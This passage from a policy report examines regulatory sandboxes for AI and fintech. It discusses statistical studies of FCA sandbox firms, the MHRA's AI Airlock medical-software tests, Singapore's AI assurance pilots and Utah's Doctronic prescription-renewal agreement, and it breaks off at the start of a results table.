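Regulators could also offer benefits other than a waiver, such as computing power and data. Demand for the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox suggests that small AI firms will apply for these, and BrightFi valued its new contacts. Such benefits are unlikely to attract OpenAI or Meta, which already have plenty of computing power, data and contacts.

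Counting firms may be the wrong way to judge a sandbox for AI. If Meta had tested Muse in a sandbox with no other participants, that sandbox would still have covered a product with millions of users. The FCA's 200 firms, most of them very small, may never have reached that many people combined.

Requiring the largest companies to enter a sandbox would solve the uptake problem but create a capacity problem. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which would take up more than a third of the places at the FCA's latest rate of 14 admissions a year.

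## Statistical studies of sandbox firms

Few firms get into a sandbox, but those that do tend to stay in business. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reported that 76% of the firms that tested a product in the first cohort were still active in Britain about two years later, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had rejected. The ScaleUp Institute's profile of the FCA sandbox gives 80% against 57%, but the 80% also covers firms from later cohorts, which had had less time to fail.

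Neither gap shows that the sandbox helped anyone, because the FCA's entry criteria, such as being ready to test, favour firms that would probably have outlasted the others anyway. This is selection bias, in which a difference caused by how the groups were chosen looks like an effect of what happened to them afterwards.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 100 firms apply, of which 42 are well prepared and 58 are not. Over two years, 80% of the well-prepared firms and 50% of the others survive, whether or not they enter the sandbox. If the FCA admits 30 firms and judges them well, perhaps 26 will be well prepared. Then 76% of the admitted firms and 57% of the rejected ones survive, the same as in the FCA's figures, although the sandbox had no effect.

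The FCA's 76% also leaves out firms that it accepted but that never started a test, some of which may have closed first. The regulator conceded that it could not always clearly establish how the same firms would have fared without its help. Some official figures have no comparison group. For example, Asia Business Daily reported in 2025 that, according to the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the average company in Korea's sandbox had gained 14 employees and 1.9 billion won in sales, but some of those companies would have grown anyway.

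### Comparing early entrants with later ones

A fairer comparison needs firms that the FCA was going to admit to its sandbox but had not yet helped. Such firms happened to be available because the FCA admitted the first five cohorts six to ten months apart. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used this staggered entry to study how financial technology (fintech) firms raise money.

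Suppose Larkfield had entered the sandbox in November 2016 and a similar firm in July 2018. For the twenty months in between, only Larkfield had entered, though the FCA would eventually choose both. If Larkfield's fundraising improved by more than the other firm's during those months, the extra improvement is a plausible measure of the sandbox's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, it isn't distorted by a firm that always raised more than the rest, or by a boom that lifted every firm equally.

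The FCA had admitted 118 firms by April 2019, and the economists found 106 of them in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. They excluded eight that were large or listed, or belonged to such companies, and others with gaps in their records. They followed the remaining 56 firms quarterly from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. For a second comparison, they matched 54 of these firms with 158 that had never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, location, industry and stage of business, and had a chief executive of the same sex.

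| Outcome after entry | Compared with firms admitted later | Compared with similar firms never admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | 15% more | 15% more |
| Chance of raising money in a given quarter | 3.1 percentage points higher | 3.3 percentage points higher |
| Chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter | 1.6 percentage points higher | 1.9 percentage points higher |
| Still operating in early 2022 | Not compared | About 75%, against 60% |

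The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services, reports that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers. That increase is from a low base. In a VoxEU column, Cornelli and colleagues put a firm's chance of raising money at 6.1% in an average quarter, rising to 9.2% after it enters the sandbox. If quarters were independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40% to 54%, which is still a large difference for a small firm that might run out of cash.

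The 15% increase in capital, about $700,000 at the average deal, is a less reliable figure. The firms raised money in only about 55 of the 908 quarterly records, and the rest are zeros. To estimate a percentage change, the economists took logarithms, first adding one to every amount because zero has no logarithm. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on the unit used to record the amounts. Methods designed for data full of zeros also gave a significant increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

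The survival result has a different weakness because it relies entirely on comparing sandbox firms with firms that never entered. Matching can account for age and industry, but no database records product quality, which is part of what the FCA tries to judge. The patent result rests on fewer than twenty quarters in which a sandbox firm received a patent. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, so many of those granted soon after entry probably came from applications the firms filed before entering.

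Firms also choose when to apply. A firm whose product has just started to work may seek investors and a sandbox place at the same time, and would then have raised the money without the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues found little sign of this. The cohorts were similar in most recorded respects, early entrants had not been raising more than later ones in the year before they entered, and adjusting for differences between neighbouring cohorts hardly changed the result. They still warn that entry into the sandbox is not random.

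### Better information or a stamp of approval

Cornelli and colleagues suggest two reasons why being in a sandbox would lead investors to put more money into a firm. Investors know little about a young firm with an untried product, and supervision reassures them that the firm is meeting its legal duties. The case officer's advice also saves the firm money on lawyers and makes it less likely to build something it can't legally sell.

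Their evidence is that the effect was larger where investors probably knew less about the firm. It was concentrated in firms less than four years old and was about twice as large for venture capital deals as for other kinds. After entering the sandbox, firms raised 4.3% more from the average foreign investor and 3.2% more from the average British one. They raised 4.1% more from new investors and 2.5% more from previous backers. These gaps remained when the economists compared different investors in the same firm in the same quarter, so they can't be explained by improvements in the firms that appealed equally to all investors.

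The evidence on legal costs comes from comparing firms by their chief executives' backgrounds. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained about half as much from entering the sandbox as other firms did, presumably because they had less need for a case officer to explain the rules.

A rival explanation is that investors treat a regulator's decision to admit a firm as a sign of quality, whether or not the supervision and advice achieve anything. Cornelli and colleagues accept that this may be partly right, but they think the larger effects for foreign and first-time investors show that the sandbox does more than signal quality.

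That argument is weaker than it looks, because the people who know least about a firm are also the most likely to rely on an official's choice. The timing also fits fairly well with investors responding to the regulator's approval. Funding was significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, and it had risen a little in the quarter before, when some firms knew they had a place and could tell investors. A test lasts about six months, so the first of this money arrived before the test could have shown much about the product. The result for chief executives is harder to explain this way, since a regulator's approval should be worth about as much to a firm run by a lawyer as to any other. Both effects are probably real, but the study doesn't let us tell how much each contributes.

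The FCA said in its 2019 report that it did not focus on whether a business model was commercially viable or likely to be profitable. An investor who treats admission to the sandbox as the regulator's judgment on either is therefore making a mistake. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that sandboxes could leave investors and consumers unsure which products are reliable and which the government is propping up.

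### A study that found no gain after entry

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favorable conclusion. They distinguished screening, where the sandbox attracts and picks firms that were already better, from momentum, where firms do better after taking part. They paired 38 sandbox start-ups with 38 other fast-growing start-ups founded in the same year and industry, and recorded which ones raised money in each quarter.

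The sandbox start-ups raised money in 17% of quarters and the others in 13%. But the sandbox start-ups raised money in 20% of quarters before entering and 16% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. In a similar comparison of 46 pairs, using company accounts, the sandbox firms were larger, with an average of 22 employees against 11, but did not grow significantly faster after entering. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that screening matters more than momentum.

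Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Cornelli and colleagues to the statistical models. Cornelli's model lets the effect of entering a sandbox vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive, so the headline figure can depend on the kind of firm it describes. Hellmann's model estimates one effect for all firms.

The two studies' estimates may also differ less than their conclusions. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entry lowered the chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points, but with only 38 pairs the margin of error is about seven points either way. That range includes the three-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found but excludes a 50% gain, which would be about ten points for firms that were already raising money in a fifth of all quarters. It is therefore safer for the FCA to claim a funding gain of a few percentage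 points per quarter than a 50% increase.

Hellmann and colleagues found a clearer benefit for firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's start-ups raised money after a year. One possible reason is that other firms copied what the regulator had accepted. For example, a British crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and anyone planning a similar platform could then expect the FCA to accept the same method. But sandbox firms were concentrated in industries that already had many start-ups, and the effect was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they examined, so some of it could be coincidence.

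If firms outside the sandbox also benefit from it, comparing them with firms inside understates the sandbox's effect. The comparison would overstate the effect if investors moved money from outside firms to sandbox firms. Cornelli and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the sums involved were tiny compared with the £3.8 billion of venture capital invested in Britain in 2016.

### Comparisons between countries

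Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, compared nine countries that had introduced a sandbox, including Britain, Singapore, Australia and India, with nine of similar competitiveness that had not, including the United States, Germany and China. In the sandbox countries, total venture investment in fintech rose by 37.7% on average and the average deal size by 86.4%, both significantly more than in the other group. The number of deals did not change significantly, but it must have fallen in at least some of the sandbox countries, since the average deal grew faster than the total. This looks more like larger investments in existing start-ups than the creation of many new ones.

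Selection bias is harder to deal with here than in the British studies. A government may open a sandbox because its fintech industry is already growing quickly, and it often introduces tax breaks or other support at the same time. Goo and Heo controlled for financial development and capacity for innovation, but with eighteen countries they could not control for much else. They also had only a year or two of data after each sandbox began.

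*Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts sandboxes in 11 of 30 European countries and finds that schemes with the name differ widely, so it separates live testing from advice programmes and legal exemptions. A study that groups these together can't show which one worked. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared twelve jurisdictions and found some evidence that fintech firms preferred places where regulators offered guidance or a sandbox to places where regulators only reacted. Because this finding groups guidance with sandboxes, it doesn't show whether a sandbox adds anything. If guidance is enough, a country could get the same benefit from an innovation hub.

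The 2025 evidence on actual sandboxes is thinner. *Fintech Pilot Programs and Digital Innovation* (Yu and Cho, 2025) uses 26,746 yearly records of listed companies to study Chinese cities and regions that the government designated as fintech pilot zones at different times. Companies in the zones wrote more about digital technology in their annual reports and raised their research spending as a share of sales by 0.24 percentage points. Spending is the better measure, because companies in a government fintech zone have an obvious reason to write about digital technology. The study covers established companies, but the zones promote a whole area and don't supervise individual firms under a cap.

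### What could carry over to AI companies

These studies measure how companies fare, but none measures harm to customers or whether a test led a regulator to change a rule or act sooner. Larkfield, for example, could raise money, stay in business and patent its program while still steering people with irregular earnings into funds they can't sell. Allen makes the same criticism of the evidence as a whole. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that sandboxes make society better off. Sandboxes cost public money, and when they wrote it was too early to study the effect on consumers or financial stability.

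The funding result could well hold for a young AI firm in a licensed trade, such as one whose software prescribes drugs or gives legal advice. Its investors would have the same doubts about the law, and founders trained as engineers would have the same need for a case officer. The prospect of funding would also give such a firm a reason to apply to a sandbox even if the waiver were worth little. The result is less likely to hold for a start-up whose product needs no licence, because there is less legal doubt for a regulator to settle.

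Sandboxes do not appear to help companies that already have capital raise more. When Cornelli and colleagues put firms tied to large or listed companies back into their sample, they found no increase in funding for those firms. The estimate was negative, but only because two of the firms had raised large sums before entering. The FCA reported in 2019 that large firms said the sandbox had sped up their internal approvals and product development. That benefit is unlikely to attract companies that release products as quickly as OpenAI and Meta, and these companies do not need a sandbox to survive or find investors.

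The approval implied by admission to a sandbox might matter more for a fast-adopted product than for a small lender. Hellmann and colleagues quote interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which sandbox firms said admission had raised their credibility with customers as well as investors. If the same happened with an AI agent, people might trust it with their bank login because a regulator had admitted it to a test, before there were results to show whether that trust was justified.

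## What regulators in the UK and Singapore learned

The studies of funding and survival don't cover what regulators learned. Most of the evidence on that comes from regulators' own reports. Regulators want their schemes to look useful, so their reports are most convincing where they admit that a safeguard failed or a test produced nothing useful. The reports cover products in much more detail than rules.

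### Finance in Britain

The FCA reviewed its sandbox's first year in October 2017, sixteen months after it took the first applications. Most of the findings concern individual products. One firm sent money to South Africa by turning pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. The FCA also found that changes in the digital currency's value during a transfer, and firms' dependence on the few exchanges that would convert it, could limit such a service. In many of these tests, the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

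In another test, a large firm and a small technology company offered customers a tool that moved spare money into savings. These customers saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers. That comparison is better evidence than a firm's own account of its success.

The FCA also learned about obstacles outside its control. Banks refused accounts to several sandbox firms, especially those using digital ledgers or hoping to become payment companies, and some firms could not run their tests as planned. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the entry requirements even for a small trial. A regulator that only read licence applications might have missed both problems, since firms without a bank account may never apply.

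The review does not name a rule or piece of guidance that the FCA changed because of a test.

The clearest link between a sandbox test and a rule came nine years later. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes a cohort of firms that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the pound. The firms tested how the FCA's proposed requirements would work in practice, so the results could influence the final rules. This approach removes much of the delay between a finding and a rule, but it works only when the regulator already has draft rules to test.

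According to the same account, about 71% of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026, though this figure is preliminary. The FCA is still working out how many of them have kept the product they tested. A firm can survive by abandoning its idea, and about a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort substantially changed their business model before a wider launch.

### AI Live Testing

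AI Live Testing, the FCA's scheme for firms ready to use AI in live markets, has attracted much larger companies than the ordinary sandbox. The FCA (2025) opened applications in July 2025 and planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms. The first included NatWest, Santander, Monzo and Scottish Widows, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The second started testing in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026) lists Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group, UBS and the credit-reporting company Experian among its eight members. Firms in the second cohort are testing products such as investment support, money-laundering checks and payments made by AI agents.

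Large companies will therefore sometimes join a supervised test. These banks already hold licences and answer to the FCA every day, so they have a strong reason to find out how the regulator will judge their AI before offering it to millions of customers. OpenAI and Meta have no such relationship with a regulator that could stop them trading.

The FCA published its first lessons on 19 October 2026, about a year after the scheme began. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. According to a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework. They clarify the rules without changing them, which may be all that most firms need. The FCA (2026) expects the second cohort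 to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish a full evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started its AI Airlock in spring 2024. The agency regulates software intended for a medical purpose as a medical device, and it wanted to know how well rules written for unchanging devices fit AI. In the Airlock's most realistic tests, AI systems run alongside normal hospital work or on past records, and nobody uses their output to treat a patient. The FCA's sandbox, by contrast, offers products to customers under a cap.

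About 40 developers applied to the MHRA's pilot over two weeks in autumn 2024, and the agency chose five. One went into administration, and the other four finished testing in March 2025. Phase 2 received 51 applications and accepted seven products. Three went through tests on data and an expert workshop, while the other four had only the workshop.

| Product | Purpose | Phase | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
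| Philips AutoImpression | Drafts the conclusions of radiology reports | Pilot | An AI judge scored poor human writing inconsistently |
| SmartGuideline | Answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines | Pilot | No invented answers to 436 questions, against 23 from a baseline model |
| OncoFlow | Extracts details from cancer records and suggests treatments | Pilot | Sparse data could lead to confident but unsupported suggestions |
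| FAMOS | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Pilot | Clinicians at one of two hospitals relied too heavily on the AI |
| TORTUS | Writes clinical notes from recorded speech | 2 | A safeguard that worked in the laboratory had no significant effect in use |
| Numan | Chatbot and monitoring for weight loss | 2 | Low-risk features can add up to a medical device |
| NHS Safe Summarisation | Summarises records when patients leave hospital | 2 | Preset checks can block an update until it passes |
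| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | 2 | With so few patients, a real decline in performance is hard to recognise |
| DeepX AI | Sorts suspicious skin lesions | 2 | Good average results may hide poor ones for some skin tones |
| PANProfiler | Analyses bowel cancer slides | 2 | Guidance did not make clear when an improved version needs reassessment |
| Octopath | Finds dividing cells in cancer slides | 2 | It found 32% more than pathologists did, which makes them a doubtful yardstick |

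Some of these findings are preliminary. SmartGuideline invented no answers in testing, but by the rule of three it could still invent an answer to as many as about 1 question in 145, and a busy hospital would soon ask that many. Most of the clinicians who tried it were trainees. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) acknowledges that the Airlock team had no access to the developers' test data, so the regulator was taking much of the evidence on trust.

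The TORTUS tests are more informative because they compared a controlled setting with real clinical notes. One safeguard, which removed invented content, worked in both. Another, designed to block hostile instructions, worked well when testers tried to manipulate the system but made no significant difference in ordinary use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate it. A more common problem came from the model itself. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's stated purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. The improvement presumably came from controls other than the one against manipulation.

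About 99% of what TORTUS produced in real conditions was correct, but workshop participants warned that people check a reliable system less carefully as they get used to it. Human checks on a product could therefore weaken after a successful trial, even if the software stays the same. The FAMOS test had already found that clinicians at one hospital relied too much on AI, partly because of tiredness and time pressure.

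The Numan case is the most relevant to products that spread quickly. A wellness chatbot can become something like a medical device as its maker adds memory, personal health data and personalised advice, even if each feature looks harmless. The MHRA warned that this shift may be "invisible to regulators until a product is already widely deployed". The product is outside the MHRA's remit until it qualifies as a medical device.

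### What the Airlock has changed so far

The pilot led to 40 recommendations and phase 2 to 31, many of them for clearer MHRA guidance. The MHRA states that the phase 2 report is not formal guidance. It passed the pilot's findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body launched in September 2025 (MHRA, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI*, 2025).

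The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) followed on 10 September 2026. It proposes staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on a British learner driver's car. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Staged authorisation resembles a cap that rises in steps, but it would be part of ordinary licensing and developers could not opt out. The government has said it will respond separately.

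One legal change is further along. A predetermined change control plan lets a developer agree in advance which updates it may make, what tests each must pass and when it must reverse one. NHS Safe Summarisation worked out such a plan during phase 2, covering changes to its instructions and to the underlying model. Draft regulations that would give these plans a legal basis appeared while the MHRA was writing up phase 2. The MHRA does not credit the Airlock with the draft, and other countries were already developing the idea, so the draft may well have appeared without the Airlock. It does not cover the lowest-risk class of device.

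Outside evaluators found that participants liked the Airlock but wanted more from it. The University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people involved in the pilot, who valued the access to experts but thought the short timetable had limited what they could explore. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated phase 2, and the most consistent complaint it heard was that the work needed to produce clearer guidance and policy. The Airlock's technical experts wanted testing to last six to twelve months, which would improve the evidence but further delay the guidance.

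The next Airlock deals with AI for mental health, which many people already use. The MHRA announced it on 23 November 2026 in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), together with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service. The announcement cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The call for applications has just opened, so there are no participants or findings yet. Some of these chatbots may legally be medical devices. General-purpose chatbots may be the hardest to classify, because people use them as therapists whether or not their makers intended that.

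### Singapore

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, made its most visible changes to the sandbox itself. PolicyPal, an insurance app, left the sandbox in 2017 as a licensed broker. Two years later MAS included insurance broking in Sandbox Express, which made entry faster but left the permanent rules for brokers unchanged. Supervising PolicyPal's test probably helped MAS decide the preset terms for Express. Most of the firms that MAS accepted went on to a full licence, which suggests that their products fitted existing rules.

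Singapore separated the testing of AI from regulatory permission. In 2023 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital sector, set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop ways of testing AI. That October the two opened the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined, along with companies that build applications and specialists that test them. No participant received a waiver or accepted a cap.

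The group started from a catalogue of existing tests for language models and a recommended basic set of them. The organisers expected the work to reveal gaps, particularly in tests for individual industries and cultures. Seven months later the foundation released Moonshot, a free tool for running standard tests and trying to provoke bad answers.

The foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, moved from models to finished applications. It paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. The published findings from that May are mostly about how to test:

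- The risks worth testing depend on what the application does and who uses it.
- Companies rarely have suitable test data at the start, so testers have to create some.
- Checking the steps inside an application can reveal faults that its final answer hides.
- An AI model can help to judge another model's answers, but people need to check its judgments.

The MHRA reached the same conclusion about AI judges from separate tests on medical software, which makes the conclusion more credible. In the Philips test, it worried that one language model scoring another's work could repeat the same errors and biases. In phase 2, it found that an AI judge alone was not a sufficient check.

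Singapore's approach avoids the uptake problem by requiring less of companies. Makers of some of the most widely used AI systems took part, which no sandbox with a cap has achieved. But the foundation has no licence to withhold, so a company could test an application, learn that it leaked confidential information, and keep selling it unless another law applied. The foundation learns about testing, and companies decide whether to act on the results.

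### Whether learning needs a live test

*Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech*, a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that regulators could usually resolve the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had underestimated what a sandbox would cost. The report suggested starting with an innovation hub, which is cheaper.

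UK regulators could have learned much of what they did without testing products. A regulator can tell from a good description whether a product needs a licence, because that is a question of law. The FCA could have asked the firms concerned and learned that banks were refusing them accounts. Four of the seven products in the Airlock's second phase never went beyond a workshop, yet the discussion of one of them, Numan's, was among the most useful.

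Regulators can learn things from live use that they cannot learn from giving advice. The FCA needed real customers to find out whether the savings tool made people save more. Nobody could have predicted from TORTUS's documentation that a safeguard would do nothing in ordinary use, and clinicians' over-reliance on AI became visible only when someone watched them work. Even in a workshop, detail changed people's minds. MHRA participants gave weight to a product's disclaimers when they discussed its purpose in general terms, but judged it by what it did when they saw concrete examples.

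The 2019 finding also comes from finance, where many new products do a familiar job more cheaply. Regulators can use what they know about slower money transfers to assess a faster one, but they have much less relevant knowledge for assessing a chatbot that people treat as a friend.

The Airlock learned much from actual use without capping the number of users, by studying past records and running systems in the background. A company with millions of users already has such records. A regulator with the legal power to inspect them could learn about common faults without persuading the company to enter a sandbox. The records would not show what users did after closing the app, and the regulator would see them only after launch.

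### From test to rule

| Scheme | Start | First published lessons | Change in rules or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox, first year | June 2016 | October 2017 | None named in the review |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Late 2025 | October 2026 | Examples of how to follow existing rules |
| Airlock pilot | November 2024 | October 2025 | Fed into the Commission's recommendations of September 2026, which await a government response |
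| Airlock phase 2 | October 2025 | June 2026 | Draft regulations on planned updates, with no stated link to the tests |
| Singapore assurance pilot | February 2025 | May 2025 | Draft voluntary guide to testing |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ten weeks after previewing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about the same gap as between GPT-4o's major updates. At that pace, a company would release four more versions before the Airlock pilot's lessons appeared and about nine before the Commission made its recommendations, which are still not law. Only the results of Singapore's pilot came out within a couple of releases, and its guide is voluntary.

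The delay affects some lessons less than others. A finding that version 4 of a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines may be worthless by the time version 6 replaces it, but the finding that people stop checking a system they trust will probably hold for many versions because it is about people. The lesson from OpenAI's flattering update is also durable, since any company can measure flattery before any release.

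Regulators can also act before they write a rule. An FCA case officer can stop a test on the day a fault appears, because the firm has already agreed to a plan for ending the test. Change control plans apply the same kind of advance agreement to products on the market. The regulator decides once which updates are allowed and which checks they must pass, so the company can release a new version every ten weeks without waiting for another decision. The regulator still has to foresee which changes matter, and it can impose such a plan only on a product that needs its approval.

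## Utah's AI agreements and the Doctronic trial

In Utah, a chatbot made by the health company Doctronic has been recommending since December 2025 whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions, and pharmacies fill the renewals. By contrast, none of the AI systems in Britain's Airlock decided a patient's treatment. The Utah trial is the fullest live test of an AI sandbox so far, and outsiders can follow much of it because the state publishes its contracts, some of the results and its later doubts.

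Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024. In health care, the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors, pharmacists and therapists, usually co-signs the office's regulatory mitigation agreements. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office invites proposals from any regulated industry, but the known agreements all concern health, where a licence is most often the obstacle.

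| Company | Signed | What the AI does | What the state waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | December 2024 | Supports teenagers' mental wellbeing | Immediate penalties if the app strays into therapy, with 30 days to correct it |
| Dentacor | May 2025 | Helps diagnose dental conditions from X-rays | Presumably licensing rules on who may diagnose |
| Doctronic | October 2025 | Renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs | Action for authorising renewals without a licence |
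| Legion Health | By October 2026 | Renews psychiatric prescriptions | Action over the use of AI to authorise renewals |
| Nolla Health | October 2026 | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels | Licensing rules, for the service in its approved plan |

ElizaChat makes an app that schools can offer to their students. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must refer severe cases to a trusted adult. The waiver gives the company a grace period if the app drifts into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have. The next agreement covered Dentacor's tool, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes as AI-assisted X-ray diagnosis.

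Legion Health's agreement covers a narrower set of drugs than Doctronic's, mainly common antidepressants. A comparison by the Utah Department of Commerce lists reasons a patient must be referred to a human clinician, including suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy. Nolla Health's AI goes further than the others by starting new treatment. It may prescribe only low-risk topical acne medicines for adults, and two doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The office has also signed agreements with August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, whose platform screens symptoms and gives physiotherapy exercises.

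In under two years, then, the office went from an app that must avoid giving therapy to one that may diagnose and prescribe.

### The mental-health chatbot law

In 2025, Utah passed H.B. 452, a law on mental health chatbots. It limits what companies may do with users' personal information and requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The office counts this among the laws it has supported, but that doesn't establish that the ElizaChat agreement led to it.

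The ElizaChat trial probably contributed little to the law. ElizaChat signed its agreement on 2 December 2024, and Utah's legislature ends its yearly session in early March, so lawmakers had at most three months of evidence from the trial. The law probably came from the office's wider work on mental health, which it had chosen as its first subject. Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* traces the ElizaChat agreement to that choice. The office also studied how therapists use AI and published a 54-page letter of guidance.

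H.B. 452 also covers companies that would never apply to a sandbox. A maker of a mental health chatbot in Utah has to follow the law whether or not it wants a waiver, and regardless of how many users it has.

### What Doctronic agreed to

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for a month. She opens a free account with Doctronic, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label on her old bottle. The system checks the label against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. The chatbot then asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness.

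If a patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. A doctor takes over if the answers conflict, if they raise a concern under the designers' preset rules, or if the patient asks for a human. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The parties signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state has posted the signed version under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). In it, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence. It makes a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions but who have no contact with the patient.

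Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Doctronic must report every month, pass on complaints and any bad health outcome it learns of, and tell users they are talking to an AI. It may not sell their data or advertise the agreement without the office's consent. Either side can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason.

Utah can't waive federal law, and the FDA regulates software that makes medical decisions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the FDA's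 restraint, which a contract with Utah can't guarantee.

The contract restricts which drugs are covered and ties the amount of human checking to the number of patients the system has served, but it doesn't cap the number of patients.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
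| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes looser review than the signed contract does. In the article, the company samples 10% of cases in phase two and makes random checks in phase three, but under the contract sampling begins only in phase three. The difference is large for the 1,000 patients in phase two, who are the first who could receive their drugs before a doctor has looked at the request.

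Doctronic's contract also lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score that the system must reach. The office's later agreements set scores. Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Nolla needs at least 95%, and its AI must never have missed a fixed rule for stopping.

### How much 250 renewals can show

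Early reports differed from the signed contract on the first threshold. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, for example, put it at 250 renewals for each drug class, but the contract set it at 250 patients in total, across all medications. The office has since changed the rule, so the early reports are now about right. Each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval.

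By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 failures.

Under the original rule, the 1.2% applied only to the mix of drugs the first patients happened to take. The drug list has at least nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners. If the 250 patients had been spread evenly across nine classes, each would have had about 28, and 28 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10%. Real patients would be spread unevenly, since many people take blood pressure drugs. The class containing blood thinners has only a handful of drugs and might have entered phase two after hardly any cases.

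The new rule fixes this, but it takes longer. Suppose Doctronic renews 50 prescriptions a month, a third of them for heart and blood pressure drugs. That group would take fifteen months to reach 250 renewals. A group with one renewal a month would take about twenty years, and doctors would keep approving each prescription until then. That seems right for a rarely used drug, though it would not be very profitable.

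All this assumes that the reviewing doctor recognises a failure. The doctor judges the information the AI has gathered, so may find it hard to notice a question the AI should have asked but didn't. Other failures take time to appear, and a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may look fine on the day of the renewal. Merck's staff contacted the families in its vaccine trial three times after each dose, whereas Doctronic's contract provides for satisfaction surveys in phase three and a yearly review of outcomes.

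### The first five months

The office published results in May 2026. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
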